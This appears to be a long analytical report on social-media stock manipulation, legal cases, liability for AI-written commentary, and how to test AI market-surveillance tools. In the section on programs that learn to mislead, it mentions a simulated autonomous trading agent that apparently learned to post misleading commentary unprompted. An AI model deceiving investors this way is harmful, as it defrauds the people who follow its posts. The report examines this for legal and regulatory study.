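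Some regulators can restrict suspects before an investigation ends. India's securities regulator, SEBI, listed one such order, *Interim order in the matter of trading in certain scrips* (2026), on 22 May 2026. Tribune's *SEBI cracks down on finfluencer pump-and-dump network* (2026) reports that SEBI accused a group of coordinating recommendations on X, Telegram and WhatsApp while selling to the people who followed them. Unlike a suspension, an interim order leaves other investors free to trade, but it needs named suspects and restricts them before the regulator has proved its case.

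### Obtaining the records

Unlike brokers, social media platforms do not have to open their records to market regulators routinely. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the SEC can subpoena a platform for an account holder's name, address, connection records and means of payment. To get private messages from the platform, investigators generally need a search warrant, which only criminal authorities can seek.

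The SEC can also demand messages from the author or collect them from victims. Victims are particularly important when a service such as WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. Screenshots may also help. In November 2025, the SEC suspended trading in Charming Medical, whose unknown promoters had urged investors to trade and then post screenshots, as Maher (2025) explains in *SEC Trading Suspension Highlights Social-Media Market Manipulation Risks*. If the screenshots show the investors' trades, investigators can compare them with the instructions and the brokers' records.

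Investigators need to act quickly because authors delete posts and platforms eventually discard data. US authorities can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and can renew the request for another 90. This is one of the easiest steps to take after an alert, since the provider keeps the records without having to disclose them yet.

Telephone companies hold traffic records, which show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation lets regulators request these records on reasonable suspicion of a breach, if national law allows. The records could show that an author called a large seller an hour before posting commentary, but the call might have an innocent explanation, such as the two being cousins.

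A US warrant can cover data that an American platform stores overseas, but a foreign company with no US presence may ignore a US subpoena. A 2016 version of the IOSCO agreement adds telephone and internet records to what regulators can request from one another, but far fewer regulators have signed it than signed the original. China's securities law forbids foreign regulators to investigate directly in China, and people there need official approval to send securities records abroad. An American investigator may therefore trace a sale to a Chinese client but still need the Chinese authorities' help to find out who gave the order.

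Much of the appeal of trading suspensions is probably that the shares trade in New York even if the company, the posters and the sellers are all abroad.

### The defence that AI wrote it

In the soda ash case, Sun argued that he was not at fault. According to JRJ, the Sichuan regulator replied that he had published several articles without verifying them and that his intent was obvious. Sun also said that he had a long-standing mental illness, but the regulator answered that he had offered no evidence that the illness had left him unable to understand or control his actions.

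In an interview with JRJ, the lawyer Bai Yaohua discusses the argument that AI had merely assembled online rumours. JRJ's account of Sun's defence does not include this argument. Bai thinks it should neither excuse the user nor reduce the penalty. AI has no legal personality, he says, so its user must answer for what it produces.

Ban, who rewrote the false story about chip orders, made a version of this argument. 第一财经's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026) reports that Ban admitted failing to check the text but said it was an AI-generated adaptation of another article and was not intended to mislead the market. The Beijing regulator replied that the new version exaggerated the story and was more misleading. It also said that someone running an influential account should have realised that publishing it would disrupt the market.

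Both regulators focused on the decision to publish. That seems right for these cases, because Sun and Ban could each have checked a specific claim about a company. However, the Sichuan regulator inferred obvious intent from a failure to verify a story. That is a large step, because a careless person may sincerely believe a rumour. The Beijing regulator's test of what Ban should have realised is easier to defend, because it does not require inferring a deliberate lie.

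The penalties are severe enough to require care. Under China's securities law, the minimum fine is 200,000 yuan when the gains are below that amount. Feng's fine for the original chip story was this minimum, more than 1,600 times his gain.

Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief said agency lawyers were looking for fraud that uses AI to deceive social media users, and for companies that fail to disclose their own use of AI properly. These are enforcement priorities, and the SEC must still prove the same offences.

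### Recommending one thing and trading another

In several recent US cases, the alleged lie was about the speaker's own trading, not the company. Andrew Left's case is the clearest example. In November 2018, he bought Nvidia call options that expired three days later. He then announced on Twitter, when the shares were at about $144, that Citron was buying Nvidia and expected the price to reach $165 before $120. According to the Justice Department, within two hours he sold everything he had bought before the tweet, at roughly $150 to $151, and made at least $960,000.

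Selling early does not prove deception, because people change their minds. Left had also placed orders to close positions automatically at prices that were often very different from his published targets. Such an order, if entered before publication, shows what the author planned at the time, so it is better evidence of intent than a sale made hours later.

On 1 June 2026 the jury convicted Left on 13 counts and acquitted him on four. Left testified that no law required him to hold a position for a particular length of time after speaking, according to Quartz (2026). He had also warned readers that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that "might" was misleading when he already intended to close the position, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

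Left said he would appeal the verdict, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 31 August 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that he also sought a mistrial because the jury had used an outdated verdict form and convicted him on an 18th count that was never part of the trial.

Steven Gallagher's case depended more on what he left out. The law doesn't generally require a stranger on Twitter to reveal his trades, but the judge ruled that once Gallagher chose to promote shares he held, he had to tell the whole truth, including that he was selling them. Pryor Cashman reports that the judge refused him a new trial on 22 June 2026 and that the financial penalties were still undecided in mid-July.

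The Atlas Trading prosecution, named after an online trading community, tested whether followers who buy at the market price have lost anything that fraud law protects. Prosecutors allege that eight social media personalities bought shares, promoted them with false and misleading posts, secretly sold, and made $114 million. One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Edward Constantinescu et al*. A Texas judge dismissed the indictment in March 2024 because, in his view, the followers had received the shares they paid for and the scheme had deprived them only of information.

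An appeals court reversed that decision on 2 October 2025. Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, wrote that the defendants had allegedly lied to get followers to part with money. It didn't matter that the defendants wanted to profit rather than cause harm, or that the shares were worth the market price when followers bought them. The court relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that fraud doesn't require intent to leave the victim worse off.

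This revived the case without deciding whether the allegations were true. Matlock, one of the defendants, writes in *Case Status* that there was still no trial date in April 2026. He denies the charges. He argues that securities fraud requires a false statement about the company or its shares, and that posts such as "holding" or "$10+ IMO" were opinions or statements about the speaker. Left's conviction suggests that juries may disagree, but it does not bind the Texas court.

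The remaining dispute is partly about which false statements are important enough to count as fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* describes two possible tests. Under the first, a false statement is important enough if it could influence the people it was aimed at. Under the second, a reasonable investor would have to consider it important alongside everything else known. The choice could matter for AI-written commentary because a model can tailor a message to inexperienced readers, and such a message might easily meet the first test but not the second.

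These cases could make some AI-written campaigns easier to prosecute. Suppose one trader runs twenty accounts and posts on each that its owner has just bought the share and plans to hold it. Prosecutors would still have to identify the trader, but they might not need to disprove the campaign's optimistic analysis of the company if they can show that the twenty investors do not exist.

### When a program learns to mislead

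No court is known to have decided who is liable when an autonomous trading agent learns to post misleadingly without being instructed to, as Byrd's simulated trader appears to have done. Bai takes the simplest position, that the user is responsible for what the tool does, but many laws also require proof of what the user knew or intended.

US law would probably be the hardest to apply. A firm that told a program only to earn money and write customer updates might not have had the purpose or the grounds for suspicion that section 9(a)(4) requires. Under the general anti-fraud rule, most federal courts accept proof of recklessness, so the SEC could try to show that the firm ignored an obvious danger. If the firm were a broker, FINRA could instead accuse it of poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

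European law gives regulators more options. A firm that never checked its program's posts may struggle to show that it could not have known they were false. The rule on undisclosed positions may fit even better, since it has no separate knowledge test. It could apply if a program bought shares, published a positive opinion of them without disclosing the position, and sold at a profit.

A court could also look for intent in the person who designed the program. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 contract dispute over automated crypto trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known. The software in that case followed fixed rules. Examining the designer's intent is less helpful when a program develops a strategy the designer did not foresee.

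The company that supplied the language model is a less obvious target because it did not choose the trading goal or decide where the posts would appear, and it usually cannot see its customer's positions. It would be easier to argue that the company was responsible if it had designed the whole trading system or had known how the customer was using the model.

If a compliance officer gets an alert that the program regularly posts good news before selling, and the firm leaves the program running because it is profitable, the firm will find it much harder to claim ignorance. But a law that punishes firms only for manipulation they actually knew about gives them a reason not to look. A test based on what they should have known removes much of that incentive, which is a strong argument for applying that test to autonomous agents.

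### Acting quickly without silencing critics

The Left verdict has worried people who publish honest criticism. The prosecution did not depend on his reports being false, and regulators later pursued some of his targets over suspected fraud, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". A short seller may exit quickly for good reasons, such as limiting the risk of a sudden price rise.

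Better disclosure would address part of this concern with little burden. Carson Block's short-selling firm used to say that it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its positions when a report came out. After prosecutors charged Left, the firm added "possibly all". Block still objects to the judge's instruction that jurors could consider whether Left should have disclosed his plans. He argues that the judge applied a rule meant for companies selling securities to a commentator who owed readers no such duty.

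His objection deserves an answer on appeal, but asking authors not to mislead readers about their own trading seems reasonable. A rule requiring authors to hold their positions for a fixed period would be much worse, because it would punish honest people for managing risk. Very broad disclaimers aren't ideal either. If every report says that its author may trade in any way at any time, readers cannot tell which authors have already decided to sell.

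Authorities should be especially careful about suspending trading after a critical report. In a suspected pump and dump, a halt stops new victims from buying at an inflated price. But if a critic has correctly exposed a fraud, a halt stops existing shareholders from selling, and the company's denial may be the only new information they get until trading resumes.

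## Testing whether AI-assisted surveillance works

An authority that acts on an AI system's alerts needs to know how often they are wrong. Vendors and regulators have announced several systems since 2024, but they typically report only one figure, often recall, the share of real manipulation cases that the system flags. A system can raise its recall just by flagging more cases. Estimating how often alerts are wrong also requires the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the system flags, and a rough idea of how common manipulation is.

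### Why most alerts are wrong

In this illustrative example, a regulator monitors 4,000 shares for 250 trading days. That makes 1,000,000 stock-days, each covering one share on one day. Manipulation takes place on 200 of them. The regulator's system has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it catches 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the other 999,800. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

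160 ÷ (160 + 9,998) ≈ 1.6%

| System | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading alerts, 1% false positives | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% | 80% |
| Trading alerts, 0.1% false positives | 160 | 1,000 | 14% | 80% |
| 1% case plus a post signal that keeps 70% of true and 5% of false alerts | 112 | 500 | 18% | 56% |
| Same, but the post signal keeps 40% of false alerts | 112 | 3,999 | 2.7% | 56% |
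| Same, but the post signal keeps only 35% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 56 | 500 | 10% | 28% |

Even with a precision of only 1.6%, three analysts could get through the roughly 41 alerts a day if a first look takes half an hour. That precision is far too low to justify restricting anyone's account. Analysts who close 62 innocent alerts for every real one might also start closing them all.

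Adding a signal from public posts raises precision to 18% only if the two signals make their mistakes independently. The developer may have measured the post signal's 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary days, when most shares get little attention. The false trading alerts come from days when a share is in the news or has become popular, and people post more on those days too. If the post signal also flags 40% of the false trading alerts, precision is only 2.7%.

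The last row shows what could happen if AI-written posts were harder to recognise. Precision is still much better than with trading alerts alone, but the system misses nearly three quarters of the manipulation, which a regulator that looked only at precision might not notice.

The mix of cases in a test matters just as much. If the regulator tested the original system on 200 manipulated stock-days and 200 innocent ones, it would expect 160 true alerts and 2 false ones. Precision would be almost 99%, but the system would be no better at detecting manipulation than the one with 1.6% precision.

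### Nasdaq's pilot in Saudi Arabia

In October, Nasdaq (2025) reported the results of an eight-month pilot with Saudi Arabia's Capital Markets Authority. The software had to find periods of unusual trading that matched a set of behaviours chosen in advance. It identified 80% of the pump and dumps "in a historical sample set compared to traditional detection methods".

That wording could mean at least two things. The software may have found 80% of all the schemes in the sample, or 80% of those the older methods had found. The announcement's headline calls the figure "detection accuracy", but accuracy normally also counts correct decisions about innocent cases, and Nasdaq gave no false positive rate. In the example above, 80% recall is compatible with a precision of 1.6% or 14%.

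Nasdaq also did not report the number of schemes. If the software found 8 out of 10, the true recall could plausibly range from about 44% to 97%. If it found 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The 80% also comes from historical cases, so it does not measure how many new schemes the authority caught during the eight-month pilot.

The software may still work well. Saudi Arabia's director of market surveillance praised a "dramatic improvement in detection accuracy", and someone in that position has seen the alerts. But the announcement was also a sales document. Nasdaq said that 50 exchanges and 20 regulators used its surveillance platform, and it planned to offer the new features to all of them from late 2025. Each customer could ask for the missing numbers before relying on the 80% figure.

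In an earlier Nasdaq trial, generative AI gathered company filings, news and other background after an alert so that an analyst could decide whether to continue. Nasdaq (2024) reported that analysts estimated a 33% reduction in investigation time, which would cut the 20 hours of daily checking in the example to about 14. However, people often misjudge how long their own work takes. A better trial would time two groups of analysts on the same alerts, one with the tool and one without, and count their mistakes.

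### Korea's crypto systems

Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) has released more detail about how its tools work than most regulators have. It built three for crypto markets and plans a fourth for securities.

| Tool | Task | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| Interval search, January 2026 | Find periods of suspected manipulation in trading data | Reportedly recovered every known manipulation period in past cases |
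| Linked-account search, April 2026 | Find accounts that may be acting together | Found all known suspects in three past cases |
| Generative system, August 2026 | Screen trading, news and posts, then draft a review | None in the announcement |
| Investigation assistant, due in 2028 | Analyse trades, suggest evidence and draft documents | Not yet built |

Jun (2026) explains in *Korea bolsters AI capabilities to tackle crypto market manipulation* that the interval search checks every possible trading period, from seconds to months, and calculates measures of abnormal trading for each. Investigators therefore don't have to guess how long a scheme lasted.

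Checking so many periods can flag ordinary trading by chance. A day has 1,440 minutes, so even a search limited to periods that start and end on whole minutes would check 1,440 × 1,441 ÷ 2, or just over a million, periods. If an ordinary period had a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking suspicious, the search would flag about ten per coin per day on average, though many would overlap. A tool that marked an entire month as suspicious would also find every known manipulation period in it. To judge the FSS's result, an outsider would need to know how much innocent trading the tool flagged and how closely its start and end times matched the investigators'.

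The linked-account search compares what accounts traded, when and how. It uses two standard techniques, according to TokenPost's *Seoul's Market Watchdog Turns to AI to Catch Crypto Manipulators* (2026). UMAP reduces hundreds of measurements for each account to between three and five numbers, in a way meant to keep similar accounts close together. HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of accounts without a preset number of groups. If a group contains a known suspect, the tool marks the whole group for investigation.

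The tool found every known suspect in three real cases, which is encouraging, but a tool that succeeded only half the time would do the same one time in eight. In two of the cases, it also flagged accounts that the original investigation had not confirmed. These may belong to accomplices the investigators missed, or to people who happened to trade in a similar way. The FSS could find out by investigating them, and that would be more informative than the tool's success with known suspects.

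The FSS admits that the tool struggles to classify small groups precisely. It expects to improve this by adjusting the settings as it completes more cases, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Enables Real-Time Monitoring and Analysis of Unfair Trading in Virtual Assets*. This weakness matters a lot for manipulation by commentary, because someone like Sun, with one trading account and a batch of articles, doesn't form a group.

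### The August 2026 system

The generative system connects these tools in a sequence. It starts with crypto prices and trading volumes, which the FSS was already collecting every minute in the spring for 1,942 tokens on eight exchanges. The system looks for "racehorse" schemes, which push up a price quickly, and "cage" schemes, which exploit temporary limits on moving a coin in or out of an exchange. Those limits help a manipulator because traders elsewhere cannot bring in more coins to sell.

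When trading looks suspicious, generative AI checks exchange notices and news for a legitimate explanation. If it finds none and the trading fits a known pattern, the FSS asks the exchange for detailed records, according to Crowdfund Insider's *South Korea Deploys AI enabled System to Detect Crypto Market Manipulation* (2026). Sun's articles looked like news reports, and at this step the model might mistake a similar false story about a coin for a legitimate explanation of its price. The FSS could test this by giving the model a mix of true and false reports and counting how many false ones lead it to dismiss an alert.

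For wash trades, the system uses Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. If a program creates fake volume with random orders of between 500 and 999 coins, none of its orders will start with 1. But honest traders also like round numbers, and exchanges set minimum order sizes, so a departure from the law only justifies a closer look. The system then applies two anomaly models. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild examples of trading, and rebuilds unfamiliar examples badly. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats examples it can separate in a few splits as unusual.

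The system compares its readings of posts and videos with price movements, then examines data such as each account's profits and influence on the price. Finally, generative AI drafts a report, and human investigators read it before deciding whether to open a formal investigation.

Some signs suggest that the new tools are useful. TokenPost reports that the FSS opened no investigations on its own initiative in 2024, seven in 2025 and six between January and April 2026. This increase may have other causes, because Korea's crypto investor-protection law took effect only in July 2024 and regulators open more cases as they gain staff and experience. *이찬진 금감원장 1년…AI로 주가조작 잡고 운용사 주주권 강화* (성, 2026) reports that the FSS investigated 20 crypto cases in a year and referred 18 to criminal authorities, which suggests that it chooses its investigations carefully. The number of schemes it missed is unknown.

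### The assistant due in 2028

The investigation assistant is a larger project, with a budget of about 4.5 billion won (roughly $3 million). *南韓金融監督院引進AI偵查系統 2028年全面打擊市場不法* (何, 2026) reports that the FSS has chosen the technology company LG CNS to build it by the end of 2027. The assistant is meant to find suspicious trades, map links between accounts and suggest what evidence to collect next. It will also rank tips and complaints by importance, transcribe recordings and draft reports. Investigators will still establish the facts, apply the law and decide on penalties, according to eToday's *금감원, 생성형 AI로 불공정거래 조사 개편* (2026).

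LG CNS plans to adapt a general-purpose model using market data and the FSS's confidential case files. The case files include investigation plans, reports and opinions on how to handle cases, according to 비즈한국's *AI catches suspicious trading traces the moment they appear*. They should help the assistant write in the right format and suggest sensible next steps. But, like the examples Korea Exchange used to train its post monitor, they cover only cases that the authorities already found suspicious.

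The FSS could still prepare a good test by setting aside some case files before LG CNS trains the model on them, then using those files to decide whether to accept the finished system. A model's success on cases it was trained on is little evidence that it can detect manipulation in new ones.

### Language models for reading news and paperwork

London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) published a fuller test of a much narrower tool. When its surveillance system raises an insider dealing alert, an analyst checks whether company news explains the price move. In *How London Stock Exchange Group is detecting market abuse*, Kellaway and Withanawasam describe a prototype that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge whether an announcement was likely to affect the price.

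The researchers collected about 250,000 announcements from six months of 2023 and selected 110. Surveillance analysts rated each on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant not price-sensitive, 4 to 6 hard to determine, and 7 to 9 price-sensitive. The model classified each announcement twice, first to find those that might be price-sensitive and then to find those that probably were not. The tool cleared an announcement only when the second pass classified it as non-sensitive and the first did not contradict this. It sent the announcement to an analyst when the two passes conflicted or neither was conclusive.

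Kellaway and Withanawasam report 100% precision on non-sensitive news and 100% recall on sensitive news. The precision figure is based on six articles, and a tool that was right only 70% of the time would get all six right about 12% of the time. The recall figure means the tool cleared none of the 64 articles that analysts had rated price-sensitive or hard to determine. That is a reasonable safety result, but a tool that sent every article to an analyst would also have 100% recall.

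If the test covered all 110 articles, the tool cleared about 5% of them and left the rest for people to read. The researchers deliberately made it cautious by instructing the model not to clear an article if there was reasonable doubt. They also refined those instructions by comparing the results with the analysts' ratings. If they used the same 110 articles for the final score, the score is probably somewhat too good. Current models are much more capable than Sonnet 3.5 and might clear many more articles safely, but establishing that would take a larger test.

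The prototype could not recognise a false post without further work. All the articles came from LSEG's Regulatory News Service, where companies publish official announcements. A report that a boiler has failed and production will stop for six months is price-sensitive whether it is true or invented. Kellaway and Withanawasam planned to add market data, expand the set of rated articles and run the tool alongside analysts' normal work. The last would be the most useful, because it would expose the tool to news that nobody had selected for a test.

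FINRA uses generative AI mostly for office work. Cook lists an internal chat tool that staff use to summarise information, compare documents and edit drafts, and other tools that summarise public comments on proposed rules and help write software. About 40% of employees used the chat tool each week. Cook describes these tools separately from the older AI algorithms that search trading data for manipulation.

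The most relevant exception is a tool that summarises and analyses investor complaints, of which FINRA receives more than 10,000 a year. A complaint may be the first sign of a scheme in a private chat group. Cook estimates that generative AI will save many thousands of staff hours a year overall, but this tool should be judged mainly by how often its summaries omit something an investigator needed, such as the name of the share or the person who recommended it. FINRA could measure this by having staff read a few hundred complaints in full.

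### Why past cases flatter a system

Tests on past cases can include only manipulation that somebody has already found. In a hypothetical market with 200 schemes, older methods have caught 50. A new system finds 45 of those 50, but only 45 of the other 150, because the uncaught schemes are smaller or work differently. A test on the known cases would put the system's recall at 90%, but its true recall is 90 out of 200, or 45%.

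The known cases were probably easier to detect than the unknown ones. Larger schemes leave more evidence and more angry victims, and repeat offenders give investigators more chances to catch them. Schemes that relied on aggressive orders triggered the existing rules, while someone who bought once, posted and sold may never have been noticed.

Known cases are also scarce. Korean authorities investigated about 40 crypto cases in the first two years of the country's investor-protection law, according to *가상자산 이용자 보호법 시행 2년···당국, 제도·감시 강화 속도낸다* (한, 2026). A developer who kept a fifth of them for testing would have eight, so each case detected or missed would change the measured recall by 12.5 percentage points. The soda ash decision is the only known published penalty in a case that combined AI-written commentary with the author's own trades, and one case is too few to calculate a useful recall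 figure.

Old cases can also be an unreliable test of language models, because a model's training data may include accounts of a famous scheme and how it ended. When shown the original posts and asked whether they look suspicious, the model may recognise the scandal rather than detect signs of manipulation. Changing the names helps, but the model could still recognise distinctive details. The safest test uses events that took place after the model's training data ended.

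### A better test

A developer should finalize the system's settings before looking at the test results, and test it on a later period than the one used for training. Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, did this with options on an Indian index of bank shares. They trained their models on 2022 data, set the alert thresholds using 2023 data, and tested the models on 209 trading days in 2024. India's securities regulator had identified ten of those days as part of an alleged manipulation scheme.

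The main model, an autoencoder, flagged all ten, plus 31 others. If the others were innocent, precision was 24% and the false positive rate was about 16%. For a single index, 41 alerts in a year is manageable, but at the same false positive rate, the regulator with a million stock-days would get more than 150,000 false alerts.

Manipulation may have occurred on some of the 31 days, because the regulator never ruled it out. Chen and Hybinette calculated how much each of the model's three inputs contributed to each alert, and found that the unconfirmed days had almost the same profile as the confirmed ones. They consider this consistent with manipulation that the regulator had not listed. But the evidence is weak, because the same model selected both groups of days using the same three inputs, so they were likely to look alike.

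Their results also show why a test should report different types of manipulation separately. Eight of the ten days involved a rapid price rise followed by a reversal, and two involved pressure on the closing price. Five of the seven models they compared missed one of the closing-price days. Tests of a system for detecting manipulative commentary should likewise score schemes with aggressive buying separately from schemes that depend entirely on posts, since a good average could hide a complete failure on the second type.

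Planted cases can supply examples missing from the historical record. Testers add invented schemes to a closed copy of real market data and posts, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram channels, and check whether the system finds them. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) makes a similar case for synthetic data, noting that its labels are known with certainty and that it can include extra examples of rare offences.

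For AI-written commentary, the planted schemes should vary in language, length, number of accounts and position size, and the text should come from several models. The testers should also include innocent cases, such as an investor who uses AI to translate an honest analysis of a share she has just bought. One team should build the system and another should plant the cases, so that the developers cannot tune the system to the test.

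Planted cases are seriously limited because nobody actually reads the posts, so the testers must decide how invented buyers respond. If they make the price jump after every false post, any price alert will look excellent, much as in the *Hide-and-Shill* simulation. They should therefore include schemes that barely move the price and schemes that fail. Synthetic data can also reproduce its designer's expectations, which is a weakness of the AIMM test.

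Even so, recall is hard to measure without planting cases. In the first row of the table, the system misses 40 manipulated stock-days among almost 990,000 that it did not flag. An analyst who checked 1,000 of those at random would have about a 4% chance of finding one or more. With 100 planted schemes, the tester can count how many the system found.

Blind review is the best way to judge the real alerts. Two analysts separately assess each stock-day in a mix of flagged and unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. Reviewers who know that a computer raised the alert may look harder for something wrong. If the analysts find the unflagged days just as suspicious as the flagged ones, the system is adding little.

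Blind review also suits systems that draft reports. The FSS relies on investigators to check its generated drafts, but a tired investigator can accept a draft's conclusion because it reads well. Testers could insert a wrong date or a misattributed trade into some drafts and count how many of these errors investigators catch.

The published results should include the number of cases, the recall for each type of scheme, the false positive rate, and how long before the price peak the system raised its alerts. They should also include the old system's results on the same data, because an AI system that finds 80% of schemes is a great improvement if the old rules found 30%, but possibly a waste of money if they found 78%.

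### Weighing the help against the risks

The strongest case for AI is that there is too much material for people to read. Crypto trading never stops, and an FSS official told The Asia Business Daily that the agency wanted to respond quickly "even with limited personnel". A model can read posts in dozens of languages and gather the news about a share before an analyst opens the alert. Mistakes at this stage usually do little harm, because a person still decides what to do next. Alerts that the system closes without human review are the exception, so they deserve regular spot checks.

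An analyst also needs to know why the system raised an alert. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) uses a score that separates into six contributions, so an analyst can see which factors produced it. A clear explanation of a score can make a wrong alert easier to dismiss, but a clearly explained alert can still be wrong. The system found 233 suspicious periods among 24 securities in 2024, but without confirmed cases there is no way to tell how many involved manipulation.

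Explanations written by a language model call for more caution. LSEG's prototype gives reasons for each decision, which helps an analyst check it against the article. But the model generates those reasons too, and they may not describe how it reached its answer. This is a bigger problem when a broker closes a customer's account because of a score nobody can explain than it is in court, where a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant posted and traded, whatever first drew attention to them.

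Privacy depends mostly on when the system starts using personal records. Reading news about a share intrudes on nobody, but collecting chat-room messages or requesting account records affects many people who have done nothing wrong, especially when most alerts are false. The FSS's crypto system sensibly checks the news before it requests detailed trading records. The FSS's planned assistant will run on a closed network, and the FSS has ruled out models that run on outside cloud services, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This protects confidential case files but may leave investigators with a weaker model than the people they investigate can use.

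Manipulators will also adapt. They can test their posts on public language models before publishing them, and they can learn from enforcement cases that describe how investigators caught someone. A recall figure from early 2026 may therefore be too high by the end of the year, even if the system hasn't changed. Regulators should repeat the test with newly planted cases, particularly after a major new model comes out.

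Authorities sometimes have good reason to keep their methods secret, but this doesn't justify withholding error rates. A manipulator who learns that a system caught 71 of 100 planted schemes still doesn't know which rules caught them or where the thresholds are.
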